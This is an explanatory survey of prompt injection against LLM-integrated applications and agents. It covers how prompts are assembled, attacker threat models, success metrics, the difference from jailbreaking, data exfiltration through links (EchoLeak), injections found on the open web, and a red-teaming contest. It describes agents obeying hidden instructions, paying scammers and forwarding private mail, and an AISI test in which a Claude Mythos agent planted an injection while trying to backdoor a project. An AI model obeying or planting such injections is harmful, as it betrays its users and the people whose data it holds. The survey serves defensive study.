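# Prompt injection against LLM-integrated applications, and automated black-box search for distraction prompts

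## How an LLM-integrated application builds its prompt

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM). Someone with no authority to instruct the model gets it to follow an instruction anyway, often by hiding the instruction in text that the software passes along. The targets are LLM-integrated applications, which put outside text into a prompt written by the developer, send the combined prompt to an LLM and use the answer. Examples include customer-service chatbots, writing assistants and programs that sort email. Attackers first found working injections by trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have written programs that search for them, and developers have set up guard models, which are separate models that flag suspected attacks. Both the reason the attack works and the information available to a search program depend on how the application builds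 its prompt.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, begins by explaining that every such model continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has had chat training. Developers first train a "base" model on a huge body of text, then often fine-tune it (train it further) on conversations in the form of messages, which the model still receives as a single sequence of tokens.

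A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow the question "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?" instead of an answer. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives this example and describes the fixes that followed. Users learned to type labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt, which made an answer the likely continuation. Developers later replaced these labels with role markers, which are special tokens that the software inserts around each message and that users no longer control.

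Today a programmer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and content, and a chat template (a formatting rule that comes with the model) turns the list into one sequence with the markers in place. The choice of markers is a convention that varies between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, share a base model but use different markers, and according to Hugging Face, either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set. For many models, the template also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers strongly affect what the model writes, but only because training has tied them to certain continuations.

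### The review summariser

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng et al., 2023) describes how an application usually builds its prompt. The developer writes a preset prompt with a placeholder for the user's input. When a request arrives, the application fills in the placeholder and sends the combined prompt to the model. It may then process the answer further, or call other services, before returning a result to the user.

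Take an online shop that offers a summary of customer reviews on each product page. A shopper can add a question, such as whether the shoes run small. The template might look like this, with curly brackets for the placeholders:

| Text, in order | Role marker | Who controls the words |
|---|---|---|
| "You summarise customer reviews for a shop. Write three sentences." | system | developer |
| "The shopper asks:" | user | developer |
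| {the shopper's question} | user | user |
| "Reviews of this product:" | user | developer |
| {review 1} {review 2} {review 3} | user | strangers who wrote the reviews |
| "Answer the question from the reviews." | user | developer |

The developer decides which reviews go into the prompt but doesn't control what they contain. A reviewer can add text to the prompt using only the shop's review form, without any contact with the shopper who reads the summary. If a product has thousands of reviews, the application may search for those closest to the question and insert only these, a step called retrieval. A company help desk can do the same with manuals, and a web assistant with search results, so whoever wrote a retrieved document has written part of the prompt.

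Some applications chain several prompts together. In one decision-making assistant that Liu and colleagues examined, the model first rephrases the user's text, and the application analyses only the rephrased version. The rephrasing can therefore change an outsider's words before they reach the later prompt.

In the shop's template, the user marker covers words from three different parties, because a marker labels a whole message and the developer has pasted the reviews into the same message as the question. A more careful developer could give the reviews their own message, which would make the label accurate but add no other separation. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that once the chat template has run, only the markers distinguish system instructions, user requests and outside data. The model's architecture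 does not separate them, and the same attention mechanism, the computation that relates tokens to one another, processes all of it.

Developers also use the markers to indicate priority. The model should follow system text over user text, and treat text from outside sources as information, never as instructions. Ye and colleagues tested how strongly the markers determine which role a model internally assigns to text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activations, to recognise each role marker by its effect on otherwise identical text. They then wrapped real user messages in the marker for outside data. Across four open models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that this was user text, and never more than 20% that it was outside data. The wording of the messages had more influence than the marker. The four models had between 20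 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not fully apply to the largest commercial models.

### Tool calls and agents

So far the summariser only produces text, and a malicious review can do little worse than spoil a summary. Suppose the shop now lets a shopper write "summarise the reviews of this kettle and email me the result". A model can describe sending an email, but it takes a tool to send one. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, lays out the division of labour. The developer describes the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model produces a structured request, the tool call, which names an operation and fills in its arguments. Ordinary program code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. In the shop's case the steps are these:

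1. The application sends the model its instructions, descriptions of two tools (one looks up reviews, the other sends email) and the shopper's request.
2. The model produces a call to the look-up tool with the kettle's product number.
3. The application fetches the reviews, appends them to the conversation as a tool result, and sends the whole, now longer, sequence back to the model.
4. The model produces a call to the email tool, with an address, a subject and a body.
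5. The application sends the email and reports that it has done so. The model writes a closing message with no further tool call, and the loop ends.

A system that runs a model in a loop like this is an agent. The reviews enter at step 3, so they are already in the model's input when it writes the email's address and body at step 4. The code at step 5 receives an address, a subject and a body, in the same form whether the call follows from the shopper's request or from a planted review. The developer can partly address this by adding a rule to the code, for instance that mail may go only to the shopper's own address, but the loop does not include such a rule by default.

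The role marker for tool results varies by provider. Some interfaces have a separate role for them, while Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that its interface places them inside user messages as a distinct type of block.

An attack on an agent with access to a mailbox can do more harm than one on the kettle buyer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. The user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, and if the attack succeeds, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

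### What the attacker can see, and how often they can try

Researchers sort attackers first by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can compute gradients, which show how small changes in the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. If the shop rents a hosted model from a supplier, both the shopper and the reviewer have only black-box access.

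How much a "black-box" attacker knows varies between papers. In Liu and colleagues' work, the attacker does not know the preset prompt, the application's structure or which model it runs on, and has to infer what they can from the responses. Hofer and colleagues' black-box attacker also lacks the model's weights, but has full knowledge of the prompt templates and tool descriptions. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A successful attack under these assumptions is therefore weaker evidence of what an attacker could do starting with only the shop's web page.

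They also distinguish an attacker who knows the exact task the user will set from one who needs a single injection to work across many tasks. A reviewer is usually closer to the second kind, because they cannot know what the next shopper will ask.

The query budget is the number of times an attacker can try candidates on the target, and it depends on how the attacker reaches the application. A shopper can type one question after another and read each answer within seconds, while a reviewer has to post a review, wait for it to appear and then check the summary. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts also raise the chance of detection. Its own tests deliberately favor the attacker by allowing up to 200 attempts per scenario.

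### Two ways to count success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the target does what the attacker wanted. A test case is a fixed situation, such as one product page, one shopper's request and one attacker's goal. For an agent, the outcome is fairly easy to check. Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated work environments in which code checks the result after each run, such as whether the agent sent an unauthorised email.

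Attempts and test cases can give very different rates. Suppose a tester tries ten injections on each of five product pages, fifty attempts in all, against two versions of the summariser. Each version fails three times:

| | Successful injections on pages 1 to 5 | Rate per attempt | Rate per page, ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 of 50 = 6% | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| Version B | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 of 50 = 6% | 1 of 5 = 20% |

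The rate per attempt matters to an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes. At 6%, they could expect about sixty successes if the inboxes resemble the test. An attacker who can keep trying to break into one particular agent cares about the rate per test case instead.

The gap is just as wide in published results. Anthropic had an attack program from the security company Gray Swan make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on, and without the company's extra detectors, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. Yet 27 of the 40 scenarios, about two thirds, fell at least once. (The figure describes a deployed system more than a single model, since a safety filter had passed 57% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.)

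A developer cannot judge from the success rate per attempt alone how well a system will resist an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2.68% and *k* at 200, that is 99.6%, so attacks should have succeeded in nearly every scenario, but they failed in thirteen. The formula also overestimates success against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred, whereas the formula predicts about 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. The most likely reason is that some situations are easy to attack and others very hard, so attackers soon succeed in the easy ones and further attempts achieve less.

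Hofer and colleagues found a result similar to versions A and B of the summariser. They used a language model to write and refine injections against agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5, over 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They repeated each search four times and tested each resulting injection six times. Injections written for one specific task succeeded in 4.5% of runs, and injections meant to work across many tasks succeeded in 4.7%. But the task-specific injections succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the pairs, compared with 30% for the general ones.

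## What prompt injection is and how it differs from jailbreaking

### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted a prompt that asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate text from English into French. The text told GPT-3 to ignore those directions and give a taunt as the translation, and it did. Goodside then put a warning before the text that it might contain a trick, along with an instruction to keep translating, but GPT-3 gave the taunt again. A day after the first post, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He based the name on SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

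Willison thought the trick mattered because companies were already building products by joining a user's text to their own instructions. Within days, people attacked one such product, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet about remote work. They got it to recite its instructions and threaten the president. Willison has since said that he only named the attack. *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), an article from Learn Prompting, a site that teaches prompt writing, credits Goodside with publicising it and the security company Preamble with finding it independently.

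Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied the attack on GPT-3 more systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022). They distinguished two goals an attacker might have: making the model print text the attacker chose (goal hijacking) and making it reveal the developer's instructions (prompt leaking).

In all these cases the attacker is the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to use the application. They planted instructions in web pages and other material that an application would later retrieve, with Microsoft's Bing Chat among the targets, and called this indirect prompt injection. The older kind came to be called direct prompt injection. Hofer and colleagues follow the usual definitions, in which a direct attacker writes user input that overrides the system instructions, and an indirect attacker puts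 instructions in outside data that the agent fetches. A malicious shopper would attack the shop's review summariser directly, while a malicious reviewer would attack it indirectly.

Some attacks are hard to classify as direct or indirect. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that scores résumés from 1 to 10, and a job applicant whose résumé includes an instruction to print 10, perhaps in type too small for a person to notice. The paper calls the person who supplies the data a malicious user. But if a recruiter runs the program, the recruiter is the user and the applicant is an outsider, so the attack is indirect.

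Some recent research on agents uses the term only for the indirect kind. The Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injections as instructions that a third party inserts into the data or surroundings an AI model processes. That definition would exclude a shopper who attacks the summariser from its own question box.

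### A formal definition

Yupei Liu and colleagues (a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied how applications build their prompts) gave the attack a formal definition in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023). An application has a target task, which consists of a target instruction *s* and target data *x*. It joins them and sends *s* + *x* to the model. The attacker has an injected task in mind, with its own instruction *s′* and data *x′*. The attacker cannot alter *s*, but can replace *x* with compromised data:

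*x̃* = *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)

Here *A* is whatever method the attacker uses to combine the pieces. The model now receives *s* + *x̃*, and the attack succeeds if the application carries out the injected task instead of the target task. For an indirect attack on the review summariser, the terms come out like this:

| Term | In the review summariser |
|---|---|
| Target instruction *s* | the shop's directions to summarise the reviews in three sentences |
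| Target data *x* | the reviews as honest customers wrote them |
| Injected instruction *s′* | recommend a different product |
| Injected data *x′* | the name and selling points of a rival kettle |
| Compromised data *x̃* | the reviews, one of which now contains the attacker's text |

The simplest *A* only adds the injected task to the end of a review. Chen and colleagues note that even this works surprisingly often. Most attackers also add a distraction prompt, which is text meant to make the model leave its assigned task. The part that states what the attacker wants is called the payload. Much of the research on automated attacks is a search for a better *A*.

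The word "instead" in the definition excludes attacks in which the model also completes the developer's task. For example, the planted review might leave the shop's summary accurate and only add a sentence praising the rival kettle. Chen and colleagues use a looser test, under which an attack succeeds if the model follows the hidden instruction, whether or not it also follows the developer's. Their test suits agents better. An attacker who wants a mailbox forwarded would much prefer that the user also get the inbox summary they asked for, since a missing summary might make the user investigate.

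Most applications also don't divide neatly into instruction and data. A shopper who asks whether the shoes run small is giving the model an instruction that the shop wants it to follow. But the same shopper isn't entitled to tell the model to ignore the reviews and write a cover letter. The shopper has some authority over the model, within limits that the shop sets, while the reviewer has none. This is why it helps to define the attack by authority. The formal definition is still useful for experiments, where the researchers choose both tasks and know exactly which text is instruction and which is data.

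Neither version mentions harm. An injected instruction can be entirely innocent in content, and that is the main difference from jailbreaking.

### Comparison with jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. In Willison's example, a user puts a request for a napalm recipe inside a sentimental story about a grandmother. The same trick can work on a bare model, so jailbreaking doesn't require a developer or an application.

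Chen and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. Jailbreaking has two, a trusted model provider and an untrusted user who wants to break the provider's rules. Prompt injection has three, a trusted provider, a trusted application developer, and an untrusted data source. For indirect injection, we should also count the user as a fourth party, since a shopper who reads a corrupted summary is neither the developer nor the attacker.

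| | Jailbreaking | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | the model's user | the application's user | an outsider whose text the application reads |
| Who suffers | people the content could hurt, and the provider's reputation | usually the developer | usually the user, sometimes the developer or others |
| Which rule the attack breaks | the provider's rules on content | the developer's limits on the task | the rule that outside text is information only |
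| Whether the requested output is harmful in itself | yes, by the provider's standards | often not | often not |

The bottom row has the most exceptions, because an attacker can inject any request, including a forbidden one. The row on who suffers shows why the distinction matters to someone buying or building software. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what they asked for, whereas in indirect injection the user is often the victim and may have only asked for a summary of their email.

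Willison made the same argument about stakes in a March 2024 post, collected in Willison (2025), *Prompt injection*. He wrote that the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. In theory, he said, a model might help someone commit a crime they could not otherwise have managed, but he had not heard of a case. The harm from an injection depends on the application, and ranges from a translation app talking like a pirate to an assistant leaking private email. His account of injection has held up well, but his view of jailbreaking was based on the models of early 2024, and more capable models might help with worse things once their safeguards are gone.

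### Cases near the line

System prompts, the instructions a developer writes for the model, are a common target. In 2022, Willison got GPT-3 to output its translation instructions along with the translation. Nothing in the text was dangerous, and no safety rule forbade revealing it. If a shopper tricks a shop's summariser into reciting its instructions, that is direct injection, because the shop allowed only questions about products. It is harder to classify a case where someone simply asks a general chatbot for its instructions and gets them, because if the chatbot wasn't told to keep them private, the user has hardly overridden anything.

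The security non-profit OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) lists the leak as a separate risk. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's guide to OWASP's list of the ten main risks to LLM applications, the 2026 edition renamed "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure". The entry now also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and workflow rules that users are not meant to see, and OWASP advises developers to assume that people will discover all of it. The same attack can fall under both this entry and prompt injection, because prompt injection is the method of attack and the exposed context is its result.

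Now suppose a shopper uses the summariser to write an essay or fix some code. The output is harmless and a general chatbot would not refuse the request, but the shop pays for it. Liu and colleagues sought this outcome, among others, with HouYi, their program for finding injections in commercial applications. It counts as direct injection because the shopper has replaced the shop's task with their own. However, it is hard to know where the shop's task ends. Few developers write down every question they are willing to pay for, and a summariser that answers a stray question about descaling kettles may be doing what the shop would want. There is probably no sharp line between requests the developer had in mind and those they did not, though some are more clearly outside the task than others.

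An injected tool call can also be harmless. In one of Google DeepMind's test scenarios, text in the result of a tutoring booking gets the model to record someone's vital signs with a health-tracking tool. This is an injection even if the entry does no damage, because the user never asked for it and the instruction came from text with no authority. Judging the call harmless also requires knowing how the entry will be used, since a made-up blood pressure reading matters more in a patient's records than in a test.

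Some attacks are both prompt injection and jailbreaking. When a Twitter user got the remote-work bot to threaten the president, the bot left its assigned task and also produced content that a safety-trained model should refuse to write. An attacker could do something similar indirectly, with a web page that makes a browsing assistant show its user abusive text. Staying on task and refusing harmful requests are separate barriers, so a model might leave its task and then refuse the new request.

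Willison adds that prompt injection and jailbreaking also overlap because many chat products enforce some of their safety rules through the system prompt, as ChatGPT did in 2023 with restrictions on the images it would generate. A user who talks the model out of those rules both overrides the developer's instructions and bypasses a safety measure. When the provider and the developer are the same company, knowing which rule the attack broke does not determine whether it was prompt injection or jailbreaking.

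The hardest case is when the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document. A programmer might tell an agent to set up a project by following its installation guide, or an office worker might ask an assistant to do whatever a manager's email requests. The user has given the document some of their authority, so obeying it is not injection. A model with StruQ-style training, which teaches it to ignore every instruction in the data part of its input, could be too strict for these tasks unless the developer moved the guide into the instruction part.

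The user gives the agent only limited authority, however. Someone who asks an agent to follow an installation guide expects it to download packages but not to upload their passwords, even if the guide includes that step. The limits are harder to determine when the request is broad. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, advised users that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than asking it to review their emails and take whatever actions were needed. Almost any instruction in outside text is suspect when the agent is filling a cart from a list, but a user who makes an open-ended request about email does want many of the instructions in the inbox carried out, and the agent has to work out which.

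An injection can also happen without an attacker. In June 2024 Willison described a chatbot built on the documentation for his own software. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil, because the application had searched the documentation for the closest match and found an example prompt that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes a company that puts an instruction in a job description to help it spot AI-written applications. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction then gives the description to a language model while improving a résumé. The mechanism is the same as in an attack, but it seems reasonable to call these cases accidental injections, as Willison does, and to keep "attack" for deliberate ones. Relying on signs of malice to detect injections would miss cases like the gerbil prompt, which had none.

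### Why training models to refuse harmful requests is not enough

Chen and colleagues argue that safety tuning and filters designed to stop jailbreaks cannot catch prompt injection. They give the reason in a couple of sentences, but the full argument has several steps:

1. Safety training of this kind teaches a model to refuse requests because of what they ask for, such as abusive text or help with a crime.
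2. Whether an instruction is an injection depends on who gave it and what authority they had.
3. Many injected instructions ask for things that would be perfectly acceptable from somebody else. A recruiter may tell the program to print 10 for an outstanding candidate; the candidate may not.
4. A model that judges only by what a request asks for must therefore treat the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's in the same way.
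5. If it refuses both, it becomes useless for ordinary work. If it obeys both, the attack succeeds.

So training against harmful requests cannot by itself stop every injection. The argument seems sound, but it leaves open how many injections such training would stop in practice.

A model's knowledge of security might do quite a lot to limit the harm from prompt injection. Real attackers often want something harmful, and a capable model can use the surrounding text to recognise it. Willison's hypothetical assistant gets an email asking it to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. No single word of the request is forbidden, but a model that knows how data theft works may find it suspicious and decline. Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker in their tests harmless goals because this knowledge can prevent damage even when the model has fallen for the injection.

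This casts doubt on the third step. Fewer attacks look like acceptable requests once the model considers the whole situation, but some still do, and attackers can choose among them. A recommendation for a rival kettle, for example, doesn't look criminal. Willison's assistant also has legitimate reasons to forward information from emails, such as when the user wants a flight number sent to their partner, and it may have no way of telling a partner's address from a thief's. An attacker may also be able to divide a harmful goal into innocent steps. Glukhov and colleagues, cited by Kurakin and colleagues, pointed out that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs for a system administrator, but together they make a ransomware attack.

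The objection also matters when interpreting test results. If a tester uses only openly malicious goals, a low attack success rate could mean that the model is good at ignoring outside instructions, or that it follows them readily and refuses only the harmful ones.

Developers can instead train a model to consider where an instruction came from. Chen and colleagues' StruQ gives the model its instructions and data in separate parts, divided by special tokens, and trains it on examples where the data contains instructions it should ignore. StruQ also removes any text in the data that imitates those tokens. In tests on open Llama and Mistral models, the hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Stronger attacks worked more often. On the Llama model, StruQ reduced the success rate from 97% to 9% for a search program that uses a language model to write attacks, and from 97% to 58%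 for a white-box method that uses gradients.

Those figures suggest that training on the source of an instruction helps with attacks that training on harmful content would miss, but they don't show that it solves the problem. According to Willison's account of an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, their automated attack on StruQ succeeded 100% of the time. The premise-by-premise argument rules out one kind of training as a complete answer, but it doesn't show how well other kinds can work.

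### The broader usage

Many security writers count jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, so they would reject the comparison above. OWASP's 2025 entry calls it a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Course notes from LMU list it as one type, alongside direct and indirect prompt injection. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies it the same way as OWASP.

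There is a decent case for grouping the two attacks together. In both, somebody writes text that makes a model do what it should not, and a security team may want one heading for them. They are also harder to separate by mechanism than Willison's 2024 post suggests. He wrote that prompt injection requires joining trusted and untrusted text, and he described jailbreaking as an attack on safety filters built into the model itself. But almost every commercial chatbot joins the user's message to a system prompt, so the joining test alone would count most of the jailbreaks he wanted to exclude as prompt injection. The two attacks differ in the rule the attacker is trying to break, though the ChatGPT image restrictions show that even this can be unclear.

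A third view, from the blog post *Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024), is that prompt injection is a technique for attacking applications and jailbreaking is one of the goals an attacker might use it for. This fits the Twitter bot case, where someone used injection to get forbidden content. It doesn't cover jailbreaking a bare model, where there is no application to inject anything into. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also distinguishes the two, but says an attacker can use either one to help with the other.

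People still disagree about how to use the two terms, and some have changed their minds. The Learn Prompting article's author had long thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, until a discussion on X involving Goodside, Willison and Kai Greshake persuaded him otherwise. Willison suspected in 2024 that it was too late to correct the broader usage. Among researchers, Hofer, Chen, Kurakin and their colleagues all keep the terms separate, though they define injection slightly differently.

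OWASP's 2026 list, which came out in August, again ranks prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives its definition as input, from a legitimate user or a malicious actor, that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. This covers both the gerbil and the stolen sales figures. It would also cover a customer-service bot jailbroken into explaining how to make napalm, since the developer did not intend that either.

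A wide definition does little harm in a list of risks meant to get developers thinking about the problem, but it can mislead someone buying a defence. Pillar Security, which sells such products itself, complains that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may well stop the user with the story about the grandmother and her napalm, but let through the email that asks for the sales figures.

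## What attackers gain from it and how exposed applications are

### The kinds of harm

What an attacker can gain depends mostly on what the application can access. Before the shop gave its summariser any tools, an attacker could do little more than make it reveal its instructions, use it for their own tasks at the shop's expense, or make it mislead its readers.

Leaked instructions are usually more embarrassing than dangerous, but they can be very detailed. On the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted a system prompt and tool definitions he had extracted from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The text covers 128 tools and, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), is 953,659 characters long, about thirty times the 31,881 that Anthropic had published itself. A competitor might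 copy parts of such a text, and an attacker can learn from it which tools an injection could call.

Unpaid use matters to the developer only when people do it in bulk, since generating one essay for a shopper costs almost nothing. Liu and colleagues estimated what unpaid use would cost the developer of one commercial application they attacked with HouYi.

Falsified output harms whoever relies on it, even when the application has no tools. The planted review that praises a rival kettle is a mild case. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in their own papers to make an AI reviewer recommend the papers.

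An attacker can steal private data only if the application holds data worth stealing, and can take unauthorised actions only if the application has tools that can do damage, such as by sending money, deleting files or changing code.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison calls three features together the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use the text to instruct the model to collect private data and send it to them. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails. For example, an assistant that reads hostile email but can't send anything might reveal secrets in its answer, but only to the user, who could already look them up.

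Each feature is useful by itself, and a developer may add them months apart without deciding to combine them. It is also easy to overlook how data can leave the application. An email tool is an obvious route, but a link in the assistant's answer also works, because a web address can contain the stolen text. When a browser opens the link, it sends that text to the attacker's server as part of the address, and the server can record it.

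Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found all three features in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker could email instructions to an employee, and if Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it put private data from its context into a web address that led to the attacker. Willison had seen similar attacks on a dozen products, but those leaked data when someone clicked a link, and EchoLeak needed no click. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the attack as a chain of bypasses, one of which defeated Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected prompts.

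In an advisory quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft calls the flaw "AI command injection" and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Copilot's strict permissions did not prevent the theft because they govern which files an employee may see, and the employee was allowed to see the stolen ones. The Aim Labs researchers objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data at all, a rule that depends on where a request comes from.

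Aim Labs told Microsoft about the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public learned of it on 11 June. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft has said that no attacker obtained customers' data this way. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that attackers could have stolen data from a widely used product by email, but not that anyone did.

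Willison's combination covers data theft but not some other harms. If an agent can delete files or make payments, hostile text can make it harm its user even when it has no access to private data and no separate way to send data out. Blocking every outgoing link doesn't prevent these harms.

### Injections on the open web

People plant injections on public web pages, though most of the ones researchers have found are amateurish. In April 2026 Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers looked for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the page around it, and then checked the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most of the phrase matches came from papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection.

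Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text asking AI assistants to change their tone. Other site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context or to promote their business over others. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and a few sites had commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and attributed most of the malicious injections it saw to individuals running experiments or pranks.

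The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts for any category, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, and the share that were pranks is unknown. It reported no victims. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, and an attacker targeting a particular company would probably choose email. The low sophistication Google found is partly a result of its method, because a search that starts from well-known phrases will mostly catch people who use them. Forcepoint, a security company, published its own findings of injections on web pages in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

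*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns that look more like crime. The first uses a website posing as documentation for a Python library. Text hidden from human visitors tells an AI agent that it can fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and the page provides a card payment link and a cryptocurrency wallet. The second uses a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling models to treat the copy as authoritative.

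Zscaler built its own agent and tried both sites on 26 models. Four paid for the key: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the fake DeBank, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged the copy legitimate in one setup, but no model did so when it could also see the real site. Zscaler called this "measurable real-world impact", which seems too strong for a sandbox with no real money and an agent with no spending limit. The scammer's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site's price, so they may well come from earlier frauds. Zscaler identified no agent outside its own tests that had paid.

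The licence scam also targeted human developers, with the same payment options visible to them. An agent that pays has partly obeyed a hidden instruction and partly believed a lie about the software, as a person might. A defence that checks only for commands addressed to a model could miss the lie.

In one recent case the attacker was an AI agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which an agent running Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that two uninvolved developers were connected to its task. While trying to get malicious code into a project that one of them maintained, the agent planted a prompt injection in a GitHub issue, aimed at the AI agents that sort such issues. AISI had intentionally given the agent open internet access, and the model developer's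 cybersecurity safeguards were off. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

None of these cases has a confirmed victim, but that is limited evidence of safety, because users tend to read only an agent's final answer and a successful injection can leave that answer looking normal.

### A public contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that made this kind of concealment part of the test. Gray Swan ran the contest in late 2025 with government institutes and several large developers. It offered $40,000 in prizes and had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

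Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with one spot in an email, file or web page where the participant could insert text. Participants could read the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. In one scenario, a user asks for their urgent emails, and text in a marketing email has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Code checked whether the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model then scored the agent's reply, which had to show no sign of the injection or the action.

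The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Every model failed at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action | about 2% | about 16% |
| Share of those in which the reply also passed | 24% | 53% |
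| Attempts counted as successful | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

The last row leaves out four scenarios from a trial round. The published rates of 0.5% and 8.5% count only attacks that met every criterion. But a user whose agent installs a backdoor is harmed even if the agent mentions it afterwards, so the top row is the better measure for many purposes.

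Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the user's conversation or know the agent's tools. A leaked system prompt would reveal some of that information. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the contest also lowered the rates by requiring concealment and counting every trial message as an attempt. Participants asked for a verdict on only about 68,000 of their attempts, and 13% of those succeeded. More skilled or more patient attackers could also do better. The organisers found that a few strong participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, and one person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

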